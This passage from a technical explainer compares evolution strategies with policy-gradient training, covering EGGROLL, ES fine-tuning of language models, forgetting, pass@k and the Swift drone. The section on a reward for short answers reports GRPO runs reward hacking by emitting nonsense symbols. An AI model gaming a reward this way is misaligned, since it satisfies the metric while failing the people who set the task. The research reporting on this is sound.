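With returns-to-go, REINFORCE needed 733 episodes for the same precision, and adding a baseline reduced that to 277. So on this tiny problem, ES with a sensible perturbation is about as noisy as a basic policy gradient. An actor-critic method with perfect predictions needed only three episodes. ES has no equivalent of this method because it uses only the total return from each episode.

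Full ES draws perturbations of all sizes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a perturbation of ±0.5 is a pair with $\epsilon = \pm 1$. A pair with $\epsilon = \pm 2$ gives an estimate of 9.4 on average, and one with $\epsilon = \pm 0.1$ gives only 0.02. Averaged over all draws, the estimate is exactly $2e^{\sigma^2/2}$, or 2.27, which is the slope of the averaged objective

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = -6 - e^{\sigma^2/2}\left(2e^{\theta} + 4e^{-\theta}\right)$$

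This curve is steeper than $J$ and lies below it, but it peaks at the same $\theta$, so the averaging does not make the final policy worse in the corridor.

In the corridor, noise in the parameters cannot replace random actions. ES often trains deterministic policies, since the perturbations already make the copies behave differently. But each copy keeps its perturbation for the whole episode, so a deterministic copy would make the same move at every step and never leave.

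### Rewards without a slope

Suppose a policy has one parameter and the return is 1 if $\theta$ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The slope of $J$ is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so an exact gradient would be useless. The average return over perturbed copies, $J_\sigma$, is smooth. If $\theta = -0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, about 16% of the copies land above 0, and the slope of $J_\sigma$ is 0.48, so gradient ascent moves $\theta$ towards the jump. Salimans and colleagues describe the averaged objective as a Gaussian blur of the original one.

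Policy gradient methods smooth the objective with random actions rather than random parameter changes, but they still have to differentiate the logarithm of the action probabilities, so the network must be differentiable. Evolution strategies (ES) don't require this, so the network can contain whole numbers, hard yes-or-no choices or a call to an ordinary program.

Blurring helps only if some copies land above 0. At $\theta = -5$ with the same $\sigma$, the chance that a copy does so is less than one in $10^{23}$, so in practice every return is 0 and the update is zero. Like other methods, ES needs a first success before it can improve the policy, and it can take longer to find one. OpenAI reports that in the game Montezuma's Revenge, random actions occasionally reach the first key, while random networks very rarely do.

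In other tasks, keeping a perturbation for a whole episode helps. A policy that picks random actions often jitters in place, while a perturbed deterministic policy is more likely to do one thing consistently for long enough to have an effect. Episode length also affects the noise in the update. REINFORCE adds up one random slope per action, so when single actions have little influence on the return, the variance of its estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. ES draws one perturbation per episode, regardless of length. Salimans and colleagues conclude that ES is attractive when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good critic is available. Discounting and critics shorten the effective episode length for policy gradients, but can introduce bias.

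They tested this on Pong by changing how often the agent could act. The agent learned about equally fast whether it chose a new action every frame or every two, three or four frames, and each run converged after around 100 updates.

Maximising an average over neighbouring policies can fail when most policies near a good one perform badly. Such and colleagues trained a simulated robot to find its way through a maze using a picture of the maze. In 8 of 10 runs, ES got stuck before a narrow passage. They explain that most perturbed copies near a good policy crashed into the walls, which lowered the average even though a few copies went further. A genetic algorithm, which can build on those few copies directly, got through the passage but then ended in a dead end close to the goal, because the reward was higher for robots nearer the goal in a straight line. A version that ignored the reward and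 selected robots for ending up in new places found the goal.

### The 2017 experiments

Before 2017, most researchers expected this kind of search to fail on large networks. Salimans and colleagues compared it with TRPO on simulated robot control and with A3C on 51 Atari games. ES was brittle until they made several adjustments. On Atari, for instance, many perturbed networks took the same action whatever was on the screen. A form of normalisation made the networks more sensitive to small differences between images. Replacing the returns with their ranks also kept one extreme episode from dominating an update.

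On the robot tasks, ES reached the score that TRPO had after five million steps, but the amount of data varied widely.

| Task | ES data as a multiple of TRPO data |
|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.58 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.88 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 1.23 |
| Hopper | 6.94 |
| Walker2d | 7.88 |

On Atari, ES trained on a billion frames per game and A3C on 320 million. ES scored higher than A3C on 23 games and lower on 28. Despite the extra frames, ES used about as much computation as A3C because it has no critic and skips backpropagation, the backward pass that computes the network's gradients.

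The larger gain was in training time. ES took about an hour per game on 720 processor cores, while A3C took a day. ES trained the humanoid in about 11 hours on one machine with 18 cores, and in 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total. OpenAI reports that A3C takes about 10 hours on 32 cores for the same task. That is roughly 240 core-hours for the fast ES run and 320 for A3C, so most of the speedup came from using many processors at once rather than from doing less computation.

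If every worker has the random seeds of all the others, it can rebuild all the perturbations itself. The workers then need to exchange only their returns, one number each, to calculate the same update. Workers in a policy-gradient system have to exchange whole gradients, which can contain millions of numbers.

The 2017 paper does not state the population size in these experiments, and later papers give different figures. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440, while Such and colleagues give 10,000. In the 2017 paper, 1,440 is the number of processor cores, and a core can test more than one perturbation per update.

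OpenAI also found that ES was up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation on recognising handwritten digits, because ES has to estimate the gradient of the error, which backpropagation computes exactly. ES is competitive only where the alternative also has to estimate its gradient from samples, and even there it remained a minority method. *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that evolutionary reinforcement learning "has not been widely adopted", but describes a use for the variety that a population provides. If a single policy collects all the data, adding more simulators mostly adds similar episodes.

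### EGGROLL

Ordinary ES becomes very slow on networks with billions of parameters, even though it skips the backward pass. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast when they load a weight from memory once and use it for many inputs. In ordinary ES, every copy of the network has its own weights, so the GPU loads each weight for a single multiplication and spends most of its time moving data.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) get around this in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* with an algorithm called EGGROLL, which they revised in 2026. Most of a network's parameters are in matrices, grids of weights between one layer and the next. For a matrix $M$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, ordinary ES draws $mn$ random numbers per copy.

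1. *Low-rank perturbations.* For each copy, the program draws two thin random matrices, $A$ with $m$ rows and $B$ with $n$ rows, each with only $r$ columns. It uses their product as the perturbation:

$$E = \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}AB^{\top}$$

The rank of a matrix is the maximum number of its rows that are linearly independent, and $E$ has rank $r$. When $r = 1$, every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, but its rank-1 perturbation requires only 8,192 random numbers.

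2. *One shared multiplication.* If $u$ is the list of inputs to the layer, written as a row, the perturbed layer's output is

$$u(M+\sigma E)^{\top} = uM^{\top} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r}}(uB)A^{\top}$$

The first part uses the same $M$ for every copy, so the GPU can process all copies together. The second part differs between copies but takes little compute. With $r = 1$, $uB$ is a single number that scales the list $A$.

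3. *Noise from seeds.* The program does not keep $A$ and $B$ in memory. It generates them again from the seed and the copy's number whenever it needs them.

4. *A full-rank sum.* After scoring all $N$ copies, with $f_i$ as the score of copy $i$, the program updates the original matrix:

$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i E_i$$

where $\alpha$ absorbs the factor $1/\sigma$. Each $E_i$ is simple, but their sum need not be. For example, a matrix with a single 1 in the top left corner has rank 1, as does one with a single 1 in the bottom right corner. In a two-by-two grid, their sum has rank 2 and is no longer a product of two single lists. In general the update has a rank of $Nr$, up to the largest rank that the matrix allows. For the matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 4,096 copies are enough. Evolving only a pair of thin matrices attached to the network, as some other methods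 do, restricts the total change to low rank however many copies there are.

The ES derivation used the slope of a bell curve, but the entries of $AB^{\top}$ do not follow one exactly. With $r = 1$, each entry is the product of two random numbers, so extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. EGGROLL still uses the bell-curve formula, as an approximation. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for bounded scores, the resulting error shrinks in proportion to $1/r$, and rank 1 worked well in their experiments.

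The EGGROLL paper reports training about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES when the population is large and the model has billions of parameters. This figure doesn't show how EGGROLL's speed compares with that of gradient descent. EGGROLL processes data at up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training.

### What EGGROLL has trained

The most unusual test was a small language model built entirely from 8-bit integers. Its only nonlinearity comes from clipping numbers that exceed the 8-bit range, which would be awkward to train by gradient descent. Sarkar and colleagues trained it from scratch to predict text one character at a time, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The largest population ran on a single GPU and was about 105 to 730 times the size of those in the 2017 experiments.

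The largest population reached a test error of 3.40 bits per byte, and a population of 2 did far worse. A transformer of similar dimensions, trained with backpropagation on the same amount of data per update, reached 3.58. But EGGROLL used around 180 times as many GPU-hours. The transformer also used plain stochastic gradient descent, while researchers usually train transformers with adaptive methods such as Adam. The result shows that evolution can train a language model from random weights and that extra computation can partly make up for limited data, but it isn't evidence that evolution needs less computation than backpropagation.

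Sarkar and colleagues tested whether low-rank noise harms ordinary reinforcement learning by comparing EGGROLL with the 2017 form of ES on 16 control tasks and games, with ten seeds each. The policies were small networks with random starting weights. EGGROLL did better on seven tasks, about as well on seven and worse on two.

EGGROLL was also used to train pretrained language models of the RWKV-7 family, which are recurrent and so need little memory per answer. After 12 hours of training on 32 GPUs, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one. Its score on another competition, HMMT 2025, rose only from 11% to 13%. In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter model could not solve any of the GSM8K school maths problems after its weights were rounded to 8-bit integers. Training it with EGGROLL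 restored part of this ability.

### When the ES update becomes the ordinary gradient

ES follows the slope of $J_\sigma$, which differs slightly from the slope of $J$. In the corridor with $\sigma = 0.5$, the slope of $J_\sigma$ was 2.27 and the slope of $J$ was 2. Sarkar and colleagues worked out when this difference disappears in networks with a very large number of parameters, $d$.

A perturbation that is tiny in each parameter can be large overall. The Euclidean length of $\epsilon$ is close to $\sqrt{d}$, so the distance between $\theta$ and a typical copy is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. With a million parameters and $\sigma = 0.01$, that distance is about 10. According to the theorem, the average ES update converges to the ordinary gradient if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$ as $d$ grows. The copies then stay so close to $\theta$ that the score is nearly linear in the parameters.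 The theorem requires the score to be smooth in some region around $\theta$, though it may have jumps elsewhere. It also requires that the score's growth be limited and that its gradient at $\theta$ not grow with $d$.

A simple function shows why the threshold lies there:

$$f(x) = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1\left(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2\right)$$

At $x = 0$, the true slope along $x_1$ is 1. The average ES estimate is $1 + \sigma^2(d+2)/2$, because each of the $d$ squares adds a little. For $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, the threshold $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.001.

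| $\sigma$ | Average ES estimate of the slope |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.005 |
| 0.001 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 51 |

Well below the threshold, ES recovers the gradient. At the threshold, a fixed share of the update comes from how the function curves. Above it, for functions like this one, the error grows without limit as $d$ increases. In the corridor, the same kind of term accounts for most of the gap between 2.27 and 2.

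A second theorem extends the result to EGGROLL, including at rank 1, under stricter smoothness conditions. The curvature of the score must change slowly enough around $\theta$. Sarkar and colleagues argue from earlier theory that very wide networks tend to have this property.

Both theorems describe the average over infinitely many perturbed copies, but a real population is finite. Even if the score were linear and free of noise, a single random direction in a space of a million parameters would be almost at right angles to the gradient. With 1,000 mirrored pairs, the cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient would be about 0.03, and raising it to about 0.7 would take a million pairs. An update almost at right angles to the gradient still raises the score if the step is small enough, but by much less than a step of the same length along the gradient. This calculation overstates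 the difficulty for networks in which many parameters have almost the same effect. Salimans and colleagues point out that feeding every input into a simple model twice doubles its parameters without making the problem harder for ES, if the noise and the step size shrink to match. On Atari, their larger network did slightly better than their smaller one.

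## Whether evolution and gradient descent find different policies

Sarkar and colleagues proved that ES follows the ordinary gradient on average if its perturbations are small enough and the score is smooth. In practice, researchers use larger perturbations and small populations, so ES and gradient methods can find different policies. Much of the difference comes from where each method adds randomness.

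### Noise in the actions and noise in the parameters

A policy gradient method draws a random action at every step, while ES draws random parameters once and keeps them for the whole episode. In a 500-step cart-pole episode, a policy gradient method makes 500 random choices between left and right, while ES makes 4,610 random changes, one per parameter, before the episode starts. When a language model with 7 billion parameters writes a 1,000-token answer, a policy gradient method makes 1,000 random choices and ES makes 7 billion random changes.

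The policy gradient update also uses more information, because the slope $\nabla \ln \pi$ gives the effect of every parameter on each choice. ES finds which parameter changes help by trying them.

*Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) compares adding noise to actions with adding noise to parameters, starting with a one-step problem. A linear model with $b$ weights predicts a number from $b$ features. The training program receives the squared error but never the correct answer. With action noise, it shifts the prediction slightly up or down, estimates how the error changes, and uses the known features to calculate the update for every weight. With parameter noise, it perturbs all $b$ weights and has to estimate the effect of each from the error alone. The bound on the number of rounds needed to bring the average excess error down to $\epsilon$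 is proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$ for action noise and $b^2/\epsilon^4$ for parameter noise. With 1,000 features, the second bound is a million times larger.

Longer episodes favour parameter noise. Vemula and colleagues' bounds on the number of samples needed to bring the squared length of the gradient down to $\epsilon$ are proportional to

$$\frac{d^2}{\epsilon^3}\ \text{(parameter noise)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{p^2H^4}{\epsilon^4}\ \text{(action noise)}$$

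where $d$ is the number of parameters and $H$ is the number of steps. The number $p$ counts the continuous values in each action, such as one force per joint, and not the options that an agent chooses between. Doubling the number of parameters makes the first bound four times as large. Doubling the number of joints does the same to the second, and doubling the episode length makes it 16 times as large. If we ignore the constants, parameter noise has the lower bound when $d < pH^2/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. For one motor, 500 steps and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that means fewer than 2.5 million parameters.

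These are upper bounds, so either method may need fewer samples. They also assume a smooth objective and continuous actions, so they don't cover a language model choosing tokens. But the experiments agree with the bounds. Action noise did better than parameter noise when Vemula and colleagues trained image classifiers, which had many parameters and made a single decision, and parameter noise overtook it on simulated control tasks as the episodes got longer.

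### Policies that survive perturbation

ES maximises the average return of the policies around $\theta$, so it favours parameters whose neighbours also score well. Suppose a policy has one parameter and its return has two bell-shaped peaks, far apart. One is 10 high with a width (standard deviation) of 0.05, and the other is 8 high with a width of 0.5. If a peak has height $h$ and width $w$, the average return of copies centred on it is

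$$\frac{h\,w}{\sqrt{w^2+\sigma^2}}$$

| Perturbation size $\sigma$ | Average at the narrow peak | Average at the broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.81 | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.47 | 7.84 |

With small perturbations, the narrow peak has the higher average return. Larger perturbations move most copies of the policy off that peak, so the broad peak then has the higher average, even though its best policy has a lower return.

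*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this on two-parameter landscapes. It compared ES with finite differences, which estimate the slope at a single point by making tiny changes to each parameter. On a doughnut-shaped landscape with zero score in the hole, ES with $\sigma = 0.16$ moved its centre into the hole. Most copies landed on the high ring around it, so their average score was high even though the central policy scored zero. With $\sigma = 0.002$, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, much as finite differences did.

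Wide perturbations helped on other landscapes. With $\sigma = 0.18$, ES crossed a flat gap with zero score because some copies landed on the far side and scored well. When there was nothing beyond the gap, ES stayed put. Finite differences could cross the gap only with strong momentum, which keeps the search moving in its earlier direction, but momentum also carried the search into the empty region when there was nothing on the far side. On a path that narrowed as the score rose, however, wide perturbations kept ES from getting far.

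The 2020 note *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* proves that the ES and finite-difference estimates converge as the population grows. But its finite-difference estimate uses the same widely perturbed copies as ES and only subtracts the score at $\theta$ from each copy's score. This subtraction is a baseline that averages out, so a larger population brings both estimates closer to the slope of the averaged objective $J_\sigma$. It doesn't remove the difference between $J_\sigma$ and $J$, which depends on $\sigma$.

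Lehman and colleagues also compared walking policies for a simulated humanoid, using networks with about 167,000 weights. They took policies with similar scores from ES, TRPO and a genetic algorithm, and measured how well each kept its score when its parameters were randomly changed. The ES policies were much more robust. The genetic algorithm mutates parameters in the same way as ES but doesn't average over the mutated copies, so the result supports the averaged objective as the explanation. But the humanoid is only one task, and they leave open what the robustness is good for.

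### Thirty copies of a language model

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used ES to train all the weights of language models with up to 14 billion parameters. ES had looked hopeless for language models because the bound for parameter noise grows with the square of the number of parameters. The first version of the paper appeared in September 2025, and the February 2026 revision compares ES with stronger GRPO programs.

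Qiu and colleagues' main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. Each ES update used only 30 perturbed copies of the model, with $\sigma = 0.001$. Every copy always chose its most likely token, so differences in score came only from the parameters. ES trained on 200 problems for 500 updates, generating 3 million answers, and PPO and GRPO generated the same number. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 new problems, with the best of three GRPO setups for each model. Dr. GRPO is a variant that doesn't divide the advantages by their standard deviation.

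| Model | Before training | PPO | Best GRPO | Dr. GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 13.0% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 27.8% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 37.8% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.9% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 42.5% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
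| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 50.2% | 61.2% |

ES had the highest accuracy on all seven models, with the same settings each time. It beat the best gradient method by 0.9 to 16.7 percentage points. But some of the apparent weakness of gradient methods came from how people had implemented them. On the smallest model, one GRPO program reached 0.5% at best and another reached 13.0%.

On mathematics, Qiu and colleagues claim only that ES is competitive. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 53.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark before training. Three saved versions of the ES model scored 76.6% to 80.6%, and three published models trained with PPO or GRPO variants scored 78.0% to 80.6%. Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set and chose the ES versions by their scores on the test benchmarks, so those scores are somewhat optimistic. ES also raised a 14-billion-parameter model from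 0.2% to 29.5% on the ARC-AGI puzzles, but there was no gradient-trained model for comparison.

### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give concise answers. The reward was

$$R = -\left|\text{length of the answer} - \text{length of a reference answer}\right|$$

For the question "3 + 5 =", the reference answer was "8". The reward doesn't depend on the answer's content, so a single meaningless symbol gets the same reward as the correct digit. The training set had only two questions, this sum and one about whether penguins can fly, and the test set had eight others.

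Some GRPO runs learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, a case of reward hacking, when GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original model was absent or very weak (a small $\beta$). No ES run did this, although ES had no such penalty. The table gives averages over four runs, with the reward rescaled so that 1 is perfect. It leaves out the models that produced nonsense. The KL divergence measures how far the model's answers moved from the original model's.

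| Training | Reward | KL divergence | Nonsense symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.86 | in some runs |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.35 | in some runs |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.0167$ | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.59 | none |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.001$ | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.27 | none |
| ES, $\sigma = 0.0015$ | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.81 | none |

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. GRPO samples every token at random, so it has many chances to produce a symbol that earns a high reward, and it then makes that symbol more likely. ES would favour the same trick only if most nearby parameter settings also produced it, and they suspect that such tricks usually work only in a small region of parameter space. They did not test either explanation directly. The second also depends on the task, because ES would favour a trick that works across a wide region as much as a legitimate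 solution.

Results varied much less between ES runs than between GRPO runs. But this consistency and the absence of nonsense under ES were both observed in one model trained on two questions, and a slightly stronger penalty prevented the nonsense in GRPO too. Both findings are weak evidence that ES is less prone to reward hacking in general.

### Forgetting and parameter movement

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026), Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley tested the same ES program on two small models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight combinations of model and task. On Countdown, Qwen2.5 1.5B reached 56.4% with GRPO and 53.0% with ES, the reverse of the order Qiu and colleagues found for the same model. Abdi and colleagues describe ES as within 3 to 4 points of GRPO, but in their results Llama 3.2 1B scored 15.2% on Countdown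 with ES and 37.6% with GRPO.

They suggest that the GRPO program, the settings or the evaluation may explain the disagreement. The evaluation probably matters, since even the ES score for the Qwen model differs by 16 points between the two studies. So far, a second group has tried to reproduce the advantage of ES on Countdown and has not succeeded.

Abdi and colleagues then tested whether training on Countdown damaged other abilities. They used HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. The model trained with ES came close to its best Countdown score after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag score kept falling with further training, to about 10% below its peak. The HellaSwag score of the model trained with GRPO stayed stable. After 500 updates, the ES parameters had moved about a thousand times as far from their starting values as the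 GRPO parameters. Abdi and colleagues argue that this movement explains the forgetting, though they measured the movement and the forgetting on only one model, one training task and one test of older abilities.

Much of the distance comes from the ES update itself. Qiu and colleagues standardise the scores of the $N$ copies and absorb the factor $1/\sigma$ into $\alpha$. As a result, even a parameter that has no effect on the score changes at random in every update, with a standard deviation of $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$, or about 0.00009 with their values of $\alpha = 0.0005$ and $N = 30$. Over 500 updates, these random steps add up to about 0.002 per parameter, or a total distance of about 80 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In some of their GRPO runs, Qiu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001. At that rate, a common optimiser such as Adam can move a weight by only about 0.0005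 in 500 steps, even if every step goes in the same direction.

Qiu and colleagues saw this pattern in their models. After training on Countdown, the parameter changes were almost the same sizes as a random walk would produce, even though accuracy rose by up to 53 points. Most of the movement was therefore noise, and the useful part was too small to notice.

### Why a small population may be enough

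So much noise should ruin a model unless most directions in parameter space hardly affect the score. Qiu and colleagues mention this insensitivity as a possible reason why 30 copies are enough, and cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning depends on relatively few directions.

A simple model shows how this would work. Suppose the score is nearly linear over the range of the perturbations and free of sampling noise. The ES update then has a useful part of length $\alpha$ along the gradient, plus random noise of size $\alpha/\sqrt{N}$ in every parameter. Let $g$ be the length of the gradient, and let $C$ be the sum of the downward curvatures of the score over all directions. Apart from the curvature along the gradient itself, the expected change in the score is about

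$$\alpha g - \frac{\alpha^2 C}{2N}$$

The first term is the gain from moving uphill and the second is the loss from the noise. If the score curves equally, by an amount $c$, in all $d$ directions, then $C = dc$ and the population has to grow in proportion to the number of parameters. If it curves in only $k$ directions and is flat in the rest, then $C = kc$ and the population has to grow only in proportion to $k$. With 7 billion parameters and 1,000 curved directions, the required population is 7 million times smaller than if every direction curved. The bound from Vemula and colleagues has to cover objectives that curve in every direction, so it can be correct and still far too pessimistic for a pretrained model.

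This explanation also suggests how ES could cause forgetting. A direction that is flat for Countdown may not be flat for HellaSwag. Noise along it doesn't lower the training score, so training doesn't correct it, and the damage to other abilities can keep growing after the training score has levelled off. Abdi and colleagues observed this pattern, but the curvature explanation remains a conjecture.

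*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether moving far from the starting parameters must cause forgetting. It found that the gains from ES depended on a small share of the parameter changes, the largest ones, and that a model that kept only these still performed well on the task. With suitable settings, ES models also largely kept their other abilities despite moving far. Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting in the Berkeley study to overfitting on its small training set of 200 examples.

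ES moved the parameters by a large amount in all three studies. Forgetting appeared in one setting but was mostly absent in others, so ES training can cause forgetting but does not always do so. Ba and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller populations, which fits the idea that few directions matter and is the opposite of what the worst-case bound would suggest.

### Few parameters or few directions

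Gradient-based reinforcement learning leaves most parameters almost unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Sagnik Mukherjee and three colleagues studied ten language models and seven training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, and found that training changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters. Training only those parameters produced almost the same model as training all of them. The subsets from runs with different seeds, data or algorithms also overlapped more than chance would predict. Abdi and colleagues found a similar pattern in their GRPO model, where about 95% of the parameters changed by less than 0.000001. With ES, far more of them changed.

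The number of parameters that change doesn't determine the number of important directions. Raising all the weights by the same small amount is a change in a single direction, while changes to only 5% of the weights can point in a very large number of directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes in most weight matrices had almost full rank, so they were not restricted to a few patterns within each matrix. Their result therefore doesn't confirm the low-dimension explanation for ES, although both could be true.

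Rounding may account for part of the sparsity. Many programs store the weights in the 16-bit format bfloat16, in which neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. A weight that moves by less than half of that can return to its old value when the program rounds it. Gradient training with a small learning rate makes many changes this small, while the random steps of ES soon move weights further than that. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest another cause, that the training data comes from the policy itself or something close to it, so the policy needs to change little. Their result has much broader support than the comparisons with ES, because it holds across several model families and algorithms.

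### How many problems each method can solve

RLVR often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt but reduces the number of problems it can solve given many attempts, as Yue and colleagues found using pass@k. Two groups tested whether ES has the same drawback.

Ba and colleagues used equal amounts of computation for ES and GRPO. They trained three models on GSM8K and a fourth on DeepScaleR, a set of harder maths problems, and tested them on several benchmarks. GRPO produced the larger average gain at pass@1. ES was ahead on average at pass@16 and pass@32, and it improved on the original model on all three measures. For the models trained on GSM8K, GRPO fell below the original model at both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons.

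The explanation they propose starts from the variety among the perturbed copies. If copy $i$ solves a problem with probability $p_i$, and the average over $N$ copies is $\bar{p}$, then

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i) \ \ge\ 1-(1-\bar{p})^N$$

The left side is the chance that at least one copy succeeds when each answers once. The right side is the chance that at least one of $N$ answers from a single model of average ability succeeds. With two copies that succeed with probabilities 0.1 and 0.5, the values are 0.55 and 0.51. However, the population has this advantage, and after training the user has only the single model at its centre. Ba and colleagues prove that the centre also improves at pass@k if the update preserves enough of the copies' advantage, but they assume this condition, which ES does not guarantee.

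Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (*Beyond the Best Guess*, 2026) found a similar result with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, ES typically matched gradient-based training with two attempts and beat it with more. Given up to 128 attempts, the original Qwen2.5 models eventually overtook their gradient-trained versions but not their ES-trained versions. ES also did better than gradient-based training over many attempts on harder maths benchmarks. For the larger models in those harder tests, Hayes and colleagues compared their ES models with published models that other groups had trained, so differences in the training recipe may have contributed.

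Hayes and several colleagues also worked on *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, but Ba's group is separate, so solution coverage is the best replicated advantage of ES over gradient methods on language models. The range of models is narrow. Hayes and colleagues trained only Qwen models, and three of Ba's four were Qwen models, counting one that DeepSeek had trained further. Both groups trained on mathematics.

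The difference may also come partly from how far each method trained the model. GRPO gained more at pass@1 in Ba and colleagues' experiments, and Yue and colleagues had found that pass@256 fell as RLVR training continued. A GRPO run that stopped earlier might therefore keep more of the original model's range. Comparing the two methods at equal pass@1 would help to separate the effect of parameter noise from that of training less far. Ba and colleagues also combined the methods, using each for half the updates. Running ES before or after GRPO kept some of GRPO's gain with one attempt and some of ES's gain with many.

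## The behaviour that reward training produces

Evolution and gradient descent can find different policies, but both strengthen whatever behaviour came before a high return in the situations sampled during training. Depending on the reward and those situations, the trained policy can become highly skilled, find a strategy nobody had thought of, score highly through useless behaviour, or skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

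Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse an idealised version of this process. Suppose an agent's behaviour is a mixture of $N$ complete policies, and it follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, which comes from a softmax over logits $\eta_i$. If $r_i$ is the expected return of policy $i$ on the training tasks, the mixture's expected return is $\bar{r} = \sum_i w_i r_i$, and gradient ascent changes each logit at the rate

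$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

If training is modelled as selection among a fixed set of policies, a policy's logit rises when its return is above the average and falls when it is below. In the long run, only policies with the highest return keep any probability. The update does not depend on how a policy earned its return or on what it would do on tasks outside training. Real training also creates new behaviour, which this model does not explain.

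### Racing a drone

Human drone racers fly through a course of gates at more than 100 km/h, wearing a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld et al., 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. The University of Zurich reports that the races took place in June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf Airport. The pilots had a week to practise on the track, and all the drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion.

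| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover, 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta, two-time MultiGP world cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper, three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time.

In Swift, a perception system separate from the policy estimates the drone's position, velocity and orientation from a camera and motion sensors. The policy receives 31 numbers: 15 for that estimate, 12 for the positions of the next gate's four corners, and 4 for its own previous command. It has two hidden layers of 128 units each and about 21,000 parameters in total. It outputs the total thrust and three rates of rotation.

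Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy with PPO in a simulator for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The reward had four parts: progress towards the next gate, keeping that gate in the camera's view, smooth commands, and a penalty for crashing. The progress term was the reduction in distance to the gate since the last step, so going round in circles, as the agent on the simulated bicycle did, would have earned nothing.

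A simulator is never quite accurate, so the researchers flew the first policy on the real track for about 50 seconds. They measured how the drone's motion and its position estimates differed from the simulated ones, added these errors to the simulator, and trained for another 20 million steps. In simulated tests with realistic physics or sensor errors, policies without this extra training could not complete a lap. Neither could a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path, although that controller was the fastest method under ideal conditions.

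Some of Swift's advantage over the pilots came from its hardware. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and it could sense its own acceleration. But its camera delivered only a quarter as many images per second as the pilots' cameras did. Swift gained most of its time at the start and in tight turns.

The policy's limits come from what its training left out. It received no information about its opponent and flew for the fastest expected time whether it was ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a clear lead could slow down to avoid a crash. Of Swift's ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and two from being slower. Swift also had no training in recovering from a crash, whereas the human pilots could recover if their drones still flew.

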